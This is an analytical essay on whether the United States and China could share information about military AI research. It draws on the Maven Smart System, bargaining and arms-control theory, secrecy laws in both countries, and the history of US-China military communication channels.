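# Sharing Information on Military AI Research Between the United States and China, and Whether the UN Security Council Could Commission an Expert Review

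## What sharing military research would mean and why it is proposed

Military research and development (military R&D) covers the research, development, testing and evaluation of military systems before armed forces field them. The United States and China both conduct military R&D on AI, and each has only a partial view of what the other is building. Scholars and former officials have proposed that the two governments tell each other more about what they are developing, how they test it, and what happened when a system did not behave as intended. The proposals are meant to reduce guesswork on both sides and would not require either to give up a weapon. A separate and much less developed idea is that the UN Security Council might appoint experts to examine the same research and publish their findings.

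Here, "AI-enabled military systems" means weapons, sensors, or command and planning systems in which AI does a substantial part of the work.

### One system from laboratory to field

The United States publishes much about its military R&D in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress provided $143.7 billion for it through regular appropriations in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon codes this money by type of work, starting with basic research (6.1) and continuing through applied research, advanced technology, prototypes and system demonstration. The largest share, $51.8 billion, went to code 6.7, which pays for upgrades to systems that troops already use or that have approval for full-rate production. R&D therefore continues after systems are fielded, and for AI it is nearly continuous because developers keep changing the software. An exchange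 that covered only work done before fielding would miss much of the important research.

The Maven Smart System, an American targeting aid, shows how much an outsider can learn as a military AI system is developed. It began as a small Pentagon team that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. The early algorithms identified and tracked objects in surveillance footage so that analysts did not have to watch screens all day. At this stage, a foreign analyst could learn that the project existed and what it was for. The analyst could also consult the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), an annual list of research programmes that the Pentagon posts online, though some research money is in classified lines. The analyst could not learn from any of this whether the algorithms worked.

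*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units, and shooting. They started with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets, while developers revised the software on a 90-day cycle. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. But changing weather worsened one algorithm's performance, and soldiers sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

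That is a lot for an outsider to know about a weapon-related trial, but Probasco had interviews and attended an exercise, and still left out the details of the system because the military was using it. Readers learn that the algorithms sometimes failed, but not how often.

After Maven was fielded, the Pentagon publicised it more but also withheld more about it. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract with the software company Palantir in 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*). In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated the software publicly. By September it had more than 100,000 users, and Stanley said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven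 Smart System*). Yet when reporters asked military commands how they used it, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. By November the responsible office had removed most of its leadership from its website, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office had just been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, as the Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence" (SI) since September 2026.

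Chinese military writers have made good use of public information. In October 2026, Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin described Maven's history, wartime uses and planned upgrades in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article from the Chinese military's newspaper about Maven's part in the "intelligent transformation" of American forces. They also wrote that Maven's accuracy drops under jamming, in cities and against camouflage, and that its output may overwhelm commanders. They gave no error rates and cited foreign media for the combat episodes.

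Americans have less evidence about China's military AI research than the Chinese have about America's. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests from 2023 and 2024 in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, invited companies to bid on AI-related projects. Some were for targeting aids, and one was for a way to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests are very specific, but they exclude classified work and are no longer online. They also show only what the PLA wanted, not what it received or whether it worked.

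### Why AI is harder to declare than missiles

Missile silos are large, stationary, and unlike any civilian structure, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses them as the easy case for monitoring. Satellites can find them, and a government can declare how many it has so that its rival can check. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical quantities that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable yet. Researchers who examine a neural network's internal parts to work out what it is doing have not produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

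Maven's capability lies mostly in software, so a satellite cannot count copies of it, and counting them would not help much anyway. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the same system now handles logistics, readiness and budgeting, so finding it in a headquarters would not reveal whether the staff there were choosing targets or ordering spare parts. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, made the broader point that possession of a general-purpose model does not predict how its owner intends to use it.

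Private companies also build much of the technology, often for civilian customers first. At least 21 software and AI firms helped develop Maven, and Bloomberg (2026) reported that the system had integrated Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. In China, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related PLA contract in two years, although state-owned firms and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led. To describe its military AI research fully, a government would have to collect information from many suppliers, each with trade secrets.

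*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites Baker's more hopeful 2023 argument that verification might be manageable if it concentrated on things inspectors can check, especially chips. Large data centres need thousands of chips, a great deal of power, and cooling. But Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes together. An inspector who counted the chips would learn roughly how much AI a country could train, but almost nothing about how its targeting aid behaves.

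### What sharing might prevent

The case for sharing starts from the fear of falling behind. Leaders have trouble judging a rival's strength if it lies in software, and *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that this could raise the risk of miscalculation. An essay in China-US Focus says that without trust or working channels, each side fears that the other is ahead and spends faster. Scholars call this a security dilemma, since what one country does for its own safety makes the other feel less safe. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that no confidence-building on AI between the two countries will work unless they get beyond this dilemma. Incomplete disclosure can make the problem worse. After Stanley's Maven demonstration, a former senior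 defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers had concluded AI was running the war in the Middle East, which it was not.

A sceptic can reply that there is no such race to calm. The 2021 CNAS paper called worries about an "AI arms race" overblown, because military spending on AI was modest and looked like the ordinary adoption of computers. That judgement is less convincing now, though even Maven's $1.3 billion, spread over several years, is small beside $143.7 billion a year. An objection that is harder to answer is that accurate information need not reassure anyone, since a government that learns it is behind may well speed up.

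Accidents are a different worry. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), ask what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. The country that suffers the damage has to decide, probably within hours, whether it was deliberate. Information shared beforehand might help it decide. Shoker and colleagues argue that if a country has already disclosed a flaw that later causes an incident, its claim of a malfunction becomes more believable.

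Sceptics have some evidence on their side. Shoker and colleagues also observe that autonomous weapons in Ukraine did not appear to provoke more escalation than remotely piloted drones. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine was already at full-scale war, where one more strike changes little. A peacetime collision between two nuclear powers could have much greater consequences. A state could also blame a deliberate attack on a malfunction, and having disclosed a flaw in advance would make that excuse more believable.

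The remaining danger is haste. A military that expects its rival to field a new system soon may cut testing short, and the rival, seeing this, may do the same. The 2021 CNAS paper calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and notes that the pressure is usually greatest just before and during wars. Its examples include Germany in the Second World War, which moved money from proven weapons into jet engines and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war. Maven is a possible, mild present-day example. The Pentagon gave itself from March to September 2026 to turn the system into a permanent programme, and the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop suspected that the rush had left security flaws. That is only a suspicion, and the order for the change included a promise of rigorous testing.

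Sceptics have a good point that armies already want weapons that work. The Scarlet Dragon soldiers turned off failing algorithms without any prompting from China. Helping a rival test better may also help it build better weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) accepts the competition but still favours sharing methods for making AI weapons perform as designed, because accidents can kill civilians and escalate crises whoever causes them. The Scarlet Dragon example is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the soldiers were in an exercise, with developers on hand and time to notice problems.

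### Confidence-building, arms control and verification

Most of these proposals are for confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that tensions do not escalate by accident. One form is a declaration, a statement of agreed facts that one government gives another at set times. Another is an incident notification, a prompt message about an accident or unexpected behaviour that the other side might misread.

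Arms control goes further because it limits what a country may build, keep or use. Verification means independently checking that a declaration is true and complete. Inspectors can do some of this, and a state can also use its own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. A confidence-building measure can operate without verification. Russia kept sending the United States information about missile launches after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as Shoker and colleagues note, and this gave the United States some reassurance. But a government can stop sharing information whenever it wants to show displeasure, and without checks it can leave things out.

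### The Security Council, and how much of this exists

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Of its fifteen members, ten serve two-year terms and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each permanent member can veto a substantive decision, so China and the United States could each block one. The Council has discussed AI in formal meetings called by the United Kingdom in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the 2025 debate as an exchange of views that did not aim at any decision.

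The United States and China do not regularly exchange declarations about military R&D. According to the American account of their September 2026 summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, though Lonergan stresses that neither comes with verification or enforcement. Scholars and other experts from both countries also meet in track-two dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a Tsinghua research centre, reports that these dialogues have continued quietly and have covered confidence-building. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed sharing information on how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that the United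 States and China did not join them.

Other ideas remain proposals. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* calls for a standing forum, modeled on the two militaries' existing maritime safety talks, that would agree on terms and routinely share information about risks and incidents. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes frequent contact between government technical experts, who would share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models without bargaining over it. The UN Secretary-General has encouraged states to develop regional transparency and confidence-building measures for military AI.

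A Security Council review is further from happening than any of these. The UN has a new 40-member scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly created it and limited it to non-military uses, as Bruun and colleagues explain. No government appears to have formally proposed that the Council send experts to examine American and Chinese military AI research, so the case for such a review has to rest on the Council's legal powers and on what it has done about other weapons.

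## Deciding what to disclose and what to keep secret

Before American and Chinese officials could exchange information about military AI research, each government would have to work out which of its secrets would do little harm if disclosed and which would help the other side win a war. Secrecy is also risky, because a rival may guess wrong about what it isn't told, yet the natural instinct is to withhold anything doubtful.

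### How a secret can start a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they would do better to agree on the likely outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. One of his answers is that leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not. If they shared this information, they could agree on who would probably win and settle on that basis. But each has reasons to mislead the other. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better bargain, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare.

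In an example with invented numbers, states A and B are in dispute over something worth 100 points, and a war would take 10 points from each of them, whoever wins. A has been developing an AI targeting system. If the system works, A is strong and would win a war with probability 0.8. It can then expect 80 − 10 = 70 points from fighting, so it will accept no less than 70 in a settlement. If the system does not work, A is ordinary and would win with probability 0.5. It can then expect only 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it will settle for 40.

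B thinks there is a 30% chance that the system works. It makes one offer, which A can accept or refuse.

- If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is strong or not, and B keeps 30.
- If B offers 40, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 60. A strong A refuses and they fight, which is worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to B. On average B gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45.

B does better by offering 40, so it takes a 30% risk of war. It would still make that offer unless it thought the chance that A was strong was above 60%.

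B learns nothing if A simply announces that its system works, because an ordinary A would gain 30 points if B believed the announcement, and so would make it too. Fearon proves a similar result for announcements that a state can make without losing anything, and gives July 1914 as a real case. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

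Evidence that B could check would work better. B would offer 70 to a strong A and 40 to an ordinary one. Nobody would fight, and B's average outcome would rise from 45 to 51.

Now suppose the same evidence shows B how the targeting system recognises vehicles, and B builds decoys. A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so it can expect only 60 − 10 = 50 from war and can insist on no more than that in a settlement. If A had kept the evidence secret and fought, it could have expected 70. So A hides its strength, B has to guess how strong A is, and the risk of war returns.

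Here B cannot offer A enough to make disclosure worthwhile. With its decoys, B could expect 30 from a war, so it would never concede more than 70, which A can already get by fighting with the secret intact. If the decoys were less effective and cut A's chance of winning only to 0.7, a settlement of 75 would leave both sides better off than a war with the secret intact. But B would have to promise the 75 before it saw the evidence and keep the promise afterwards, when A could hold out for only 60. Fearon calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem, his other main explanation for war.

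Real disputes involve more than one offer and one reply. Fearon wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how hiding capabilities leads to disagreements about strength, though he thought the idea plausible. He illustrates it with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. The 30% in the example should therefore not be read as a forecast, but the example does show why a government that wants peace might sensibly refuse to disclose something.

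Fearon also makes an exception that gives a reason to hold regular exchanges. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly on similar matters can build reputations, and then even a plain statement may carry some weight.

### When checking reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found much the same difficulty in arms control. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. The watcher has to see enough to catch cheating reliably, but if it sees too much, it may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping to the deal. No agreement is possible when catching cheating requires more openness than the watched state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

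They found this trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could track without inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two sides later agreed to narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American negotiators had found a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

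By this account, software should be among the hardest things to open up, because the trade-off is worst for items that are small, quick to produce at many sites, similar to civilian products, and close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the leading open AI models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. That figure is for the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Barnett adds that governments may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified AI programmes, even if they have nothing forbidden there.

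Software is also harder than missiles to inspect without revealing secrets. The INF sensor could identify a missile without exposing its design. An inspector has to run a targeting model on many images to learn how it behaves, and could use the same access to look for images that fool it. Technical methods that reveal less may help, but they would have to satisfy two militaries that expect each other to cheat.

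The theory is less discouraging for an information exchange than for a treaty. If neither side has promised to limit anything, there are no violations to detect, so an exchange can work with less openness than a treaty needs. An account of how a military tests its systems can be useful even if it leaves a lot out.

Software also changes faster than the weapons Coe and Vaynman studied. Maven's developers revised it every 90 days during the Scarlet Dragon exercises, so a flaw that would be dangerous to disclose in March might be fixed by September. Disclosure becomes safer over time only for flaws that engineers can fix. Bad weather will still interfere with cameras after software updates, so knowing which weather is worst would remain useful to a rival.

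### When states choose to show their strength

Militaries sometimes reveal capabilities they could have kept secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. They found that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could replace it and if the enemy would struggle to counter it.

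*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) draws its examples mostly from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviets could make their submarines quieter if they learned of it. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover part of its advantage. In 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to show that the Soviets were lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Green and Long suggest that this was an easier choice, because the interception method was hardly unique and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

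Robert Work, who set up Maven, described the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The Pentagon has handled Maven in roughly this way, publicising the system's reach but not how commands use it. A rival can do little with the number of users. Error rates for particular kinds of target would be more dangerous to release, because a rival could exploit them with cheap paint, netting and decoys.

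*Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of Green and Long's work, recommends this sort of partial disclosure, in which a military shows what a weapon can do but hides the technical data. It also warns that appearances mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while better American ships kept missiles out of sight in their hulls. Outsiders can see even less of an AI system, perhaps only a demonstration on a screen, and the Maven demonstration misled some viewers.

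Green and Long are a good guide to which secrets are safe to reveal, but the states they discuss reveal secrets to impress other states. An exchange meant to prevent accidents would require governments to admit failures, which makes them look weaker. Green and Long also recommend deception, and describe how the United States apparently fed the Soviets false details about stealth aircraft in the 1980s while letting them learn that the aircraft worked. This may have been good strategy, but it gives a Chinese officer who knows the story a reason to distrust any technical document from the Pentagon. Americans have as much reason to distrust Chinese documents.

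Disclosure can spread technology as well as prompt countermeasures. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) shifted the debate to this danger. The spread of technology matters more for software than for submarines, because a rival that obtains a model can run the original rather than having to build a copy.

### What each kind of information would give away

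These arguments suggest a rough order, from what is safest to share to what is most dangerous.

| Information | What the rival learns | What the discloser loses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and general doctrine | Which uses the government rules out, and who must approve an attack | Some freedom to change its mind |
| Budgets | The size and direction of the effort | Early secrecy about its priorities |
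| Testing procedures | How much evidence the military wants before it fields a system | Hints about what it does not test, and useful advice for a competitor |
| Incidents | One way in which a system fails | Reputation, and protection for the flaw until engineers fix it |
| Performance results | Whether the system works, and where it does not | Surprise, and a head start against countermeasures |
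| Code, training data and model weights | How to copy the system and how to fool it | Most of the advantage, permanently |

Policy belongs at the top of the list of what to disclose only if it stays general. A rule that a human must approve each strike reveals little. A plan for how drones and ships would attack together is also doctrine, but as Fearon notes, states rarely publicise war plans. However, general policy is easy to announce, and a government that meant to break the rule would announce it too.

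Budgets are harder to fake over many years, at least where a legislature votes on them. The United States already publishes most of its military research budget, so sending it to Beijing would reveal almost nothing new. China would be revealing more. Coe and Vaynman point out that voluntary reports can let a rival infer more than the reporting state meant to disclose. For example, a sudden jump in one budget line might point to a breakthrough.

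Testing procedures seem the most promising place to start. A military could say whether it tests targeting software with live fire, whether it repeats the tests after each update, and who has the authority to stop a system from entering service. It could do this without disclosing how well a system scored. Details carry some risk, because if a list of test conditions includes desert and sea but not snow, a rival will notice the omission. A government can reduce this risk by describing the testing process without listing the conditions.

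Incidents could be more or less sensitive than the table suggests. If an autonomous American ship hits a Chinese vessel in daylight, China already knows about the collision, and an American explanation reveals little beyond the cause. Disclosing a laboratory failure could reveal more, because the rival may not know that the system exists. Admissions of failure are more believable than boasts, since a government normally gains nothing by inventing them, though it might do so to prepare an excuse for a later attack or to look weaker than it is.

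How much performance results reveal depends on how finely a government breaks them down. Chinese military writers already list conditions in which Maven performs poorly, but they don't give error rates. If the Pentagon released a figure for each condition, the Chinese military could work out which defence to buy. A single average would be less useful for that purpose, but it would also reveal little about the risk of an accident.

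Code, data and weights should stay out of any exchange. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but that a few are enough to run it. A rival that received the weights would get most of the value of the training without paying for it. Lending the weights for inspection would not be much safer, because nobody can reliably verify that the borrower has deleted every copy.

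Someone in each government also has to know what there is to disclose. Green and Long describe how the Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through special access programmes, which only a few named people may know about. In some classified war games, players must take it on trust that a secret weapon exists and works. An official without access to these programmes could draft a statement on AI testing that promises something a hidden project already contradicts. Too much secrecy can also hurt the military. Holmes warns that a weapon may fail in combat if its users cannot practise with it under realistic conditions.

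### Legal limits in the United States

The most specific American restriction is section 1201 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000, which Congress passed in 1999. The U.S. Code still carried it in August 2025, with amendments from 2009 and 2011. It forbids the Secretary of Defense to authorise contacts between the armed forces and representatives of the PLA if they would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects:

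- force projection, nuclear operations and military space operations;
- advanced logistics, and advanced combined-arms or joint combat;
- surveillance and reconnaissance;
- chemical and biological defence, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction;
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare;
- any other advanced capability of the armed forces;
- arms sales and transfers of military technology;
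- classified or restricted information;
- access to a Defense Department laboratory.

The only exception is for search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations or exercises. An exercise like Scarlet Dragon would probably count as a warfighting experiment, and almost any military AI system is an advanced capability.

Still, the section forbids conversations about these subjects only if the exposure would also be inappropriate and create a security risk, which leaves the Secretary some judgement. A public policy on human approval or a general description of testing should be allowed. Incident notifications have no specific exemption, so an officer would need clearance to explain why a drone malfunctioned. The section covers only contacts between the two militaries, so its wording does not restrict talks between American and Chinese diplomats.

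The Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* says that Chinese officers had enjoyed broad access to American warships, exercises and even manuals, and that Congress passed the law after learning of Chinese nuclear espionage. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was arguing for tighter limits. Zhou Bo, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote in China-US Focus in 2015 that the law had done more lasting harm to relations between the two militaries than anything else.

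Classification applies more widely, because it binds civilian officials as well as soldiers, but it is easier to change. The executive branch can declassify a document it wants to share, whereas only Congress can repeal section 1201. American export controls on arms also cover technical data, and they put China among the countries for which the government normally refuses licences. A contractor therefore could not give Chinese engineers the design of a targeting system just because the Pentagon had joined an exchange. These controls generally do not apply to information that is already public, which is one advantage of publishing a declaration instead of sharing it privately.

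### Legal limits in China

China's secrecy rules are broader and leave more to official discretion. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since May 2024, covers secrets about national defence, the armed forces, and science and technology, as well as anything else the state secrecy authority designates. Companies and ordinary citizens, like officials, must protect these secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the law's original definition of a state secret.

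Even a document outside that definition may not be safe to share. According to Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, the 2024 revision added a loosely defined category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but still need protection. The Counter-Espionage Law is also a concern. A&O Shearman, another law firm, explains that giving foreigners unmarked material can be illegal if it concerns national security. The test in an earlier judicial interpretation was whether the person knew, or should have known, that the material concerned national security. A Chinese engineer at a conference therefore can't assume that material is safe to share because it isn't stamped "secret".

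Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes the revision of the state secrets law as part of a wider push that includes the 2021 Data Security Law. Under the Data Security Law, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, sets separate rules for protecting military data. The state secrets law also gives the commission the power to define military secrets.

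This concentration of power could help an exchange. If the commission wanted to release a description of the PLA's testing procedures, it could change the scope of military secrecy without a legislative vote. China Justice Observer (2024) reports that new implementing rules require bodies with classification powers to keep lists of their secrets and revise them promptly. But without written permission from the top, Chinese experts have good reason to say nothing beyond what is already in print. They may also find it difficult to travel. Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that a draft of the revision required state employees with access to secrets to get approval before going abroad, including for a period after they left the job.

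### Whom transparency favours

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued, mainly about nuclear weapons, that transparency favours the stronger side. A strong state can frighten its rivals by showing its forces, while a weaker one is protected partly by its rivals' uncertainty about exactly what it has. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, is similarly cautious, though not in terms of strength. Sun considers mutual transparency about key strategic capabilities difficult to achieve soon, and recommends that the two governments first build on principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks.

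The worked example supports the Chinese argument up to a point. If B had put the chance of a strong A at 70% instead of 30%, it would have offered 70 to be safe. An ordinary A would then have received 30 points more than it could expect from a war, and would have lost all 30 by disclosing. Some Americans also give China reason to worry. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, who said that talks help the United States see China's successes and failures in AI. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

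The best reply is that uncertainty can also make a stronger state expect the worst. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq's fear was reasonable, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the inspection body, but hiding its weakness did not prevent the invasion. China is far stronger than Iraq was, so the more likely result of its secrecy is higher American spending on weapons. The argument for secrecy also has little bearing on testing procedures or accidents, which reveal less about who is ahead.

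Americans complain that China gets more information than it gives, since its analysts can read American budgets, hearings and newspapers without offering anything in return. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, American officials likewise thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, so they pushed for inspections that Moscow resisted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2010) records a long debate in Washington over whether meetings with the PLA did much to advance American aims.

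The United States publishes its budgets for Congress and its own voters, and would continue to do so without an exchange. Sending China a copy therefore gives away very little, and anything China sends back is a gain. The two governments could also exchange the same kind of information, such as accounts of their testing procedures, without trying to equalize everything each already knows. Their positions would still be unequal, because a Chinese analyst could compare the American account with hearings, audits and newspaper reports, while an American analyst would have much less to compare with the Chinese one.

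## What the two governments have already agreed

The American and Chinese militaries have set up several communication channels since 1998, mainly to prevent collisions at sea and in the air and to talk during a crisis. Civilian officials began separate talks on AI in 2024. The two have hardly overlapped. Foreign and economic ministries mostly handle the AI talks, while the military officers who meet regularly discuss ships and aircraft.

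### Ships, aircraft and telephones

The two defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the oldest of the military channels, in January 1998. It provides for a yearly meeting, with smaller working groups in between. Officers discuss search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how each navy interprets the international rules for avoiding collisions. They also review recent encounters that one side considered dangerous. The agreement did not set new rules for captains or create a way for the governments to reach each other in an emergency.

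A Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had commanded US forces in the Pacific, yet he spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take his calls. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement to discuss the collision until September.

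The defence telephone link was meant to solve this problem. It has connected the Pentagon to the Chinese defence ministry since 2008, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call. Staff arrange most calls beforehand, and neither government publishes a full list of them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an earlier failure in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

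Direct calls between commanders have worked at least once. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, who took both calls. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence reports had shown the Chinese worrying about an American attack, and that he had called to assure them that none was coming. Milley was offering reassurance that the other side wanted, which is easier than asking it to explain something embarrassing.

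Two memoranda followed in 2014. In the first, the two militaries agreed to notify each other of major military activities. One annex covers developments in security policy and strategy, such as new defence white papers, and another the observation of each other's exercises. The notifications are voluntary, and there is no regular public count of them.

The second memorandum contains rules for encounters between ships. Crews should identify themselves by radio, say how they intend to manoeuvre, and keep a safe distance. In 2015 the two sides added an annex on encounters between aircraft and another on using the telephone link in a military crisis.

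These rules have not prevented dangerous encounters. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer USS Decatur near a reef in the South China Sea. The US Navy called the manoeuvre unsafe, and China replied that the American ship should not have been there, a dispute that better radio procedure would not have settled.

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the message but left with the drone. China returned it five days after taking it, following negotiations between the two governments. The Chinese crew either could not or would not settle the matter at the scene, even though the two ships were in radio contact. An accident with an autonomous weapon might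 be harder to resolve at sea, because even the crew that launched the weapon might not know why it had acted as it did.

### The break in 2022

China has repeatedly suspended military contacts to show displeasure, often over Taiwan. In August 2022, three days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings, the yearly defence policy talks and planned calls between regional commanders. It did not renounce the telephone link or the 2014 memoranda, but they were not much help. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked at once to speak to the Chinese defence minister. The ministry refused and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

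Encounters in the air were also becoming more dangerous. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the entire previous decade. The Pentagon itself judged which intercepts were risky. The rise began in 2021, before China cancelled the talks, so the cancellation cannot be the only cause.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the contacts when they met in California in November 2023. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. The maritime working group met in Hawaii that April, for the first time since December 2021, and met again in Shanghai and Hawaii in 2025.

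Godek and Elmgren, who want to base an AI dialogue on the maritime agreement, argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit practically or strategically. The maritime talks resumed after the 2022 break, as they had after an earlier one in 2010. But their narrow scope did not protect them from a dispute over another issue, and the two presidents revived them. An exchange on AI could therefore survive for decades and still be unavailable when it was most needed.

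Some of China's reluctance is specific to the sea. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said in 2023 that foreign warships and aircraft should stay away from Chinese waters and airspace to avoid incidents. On this view, safety rules mainly help the United States keep operating near China's coast. The objection applies less to an exchange about how each military tests its software at home, though it would apply fully to a notification about a drone ship near Taiwan.

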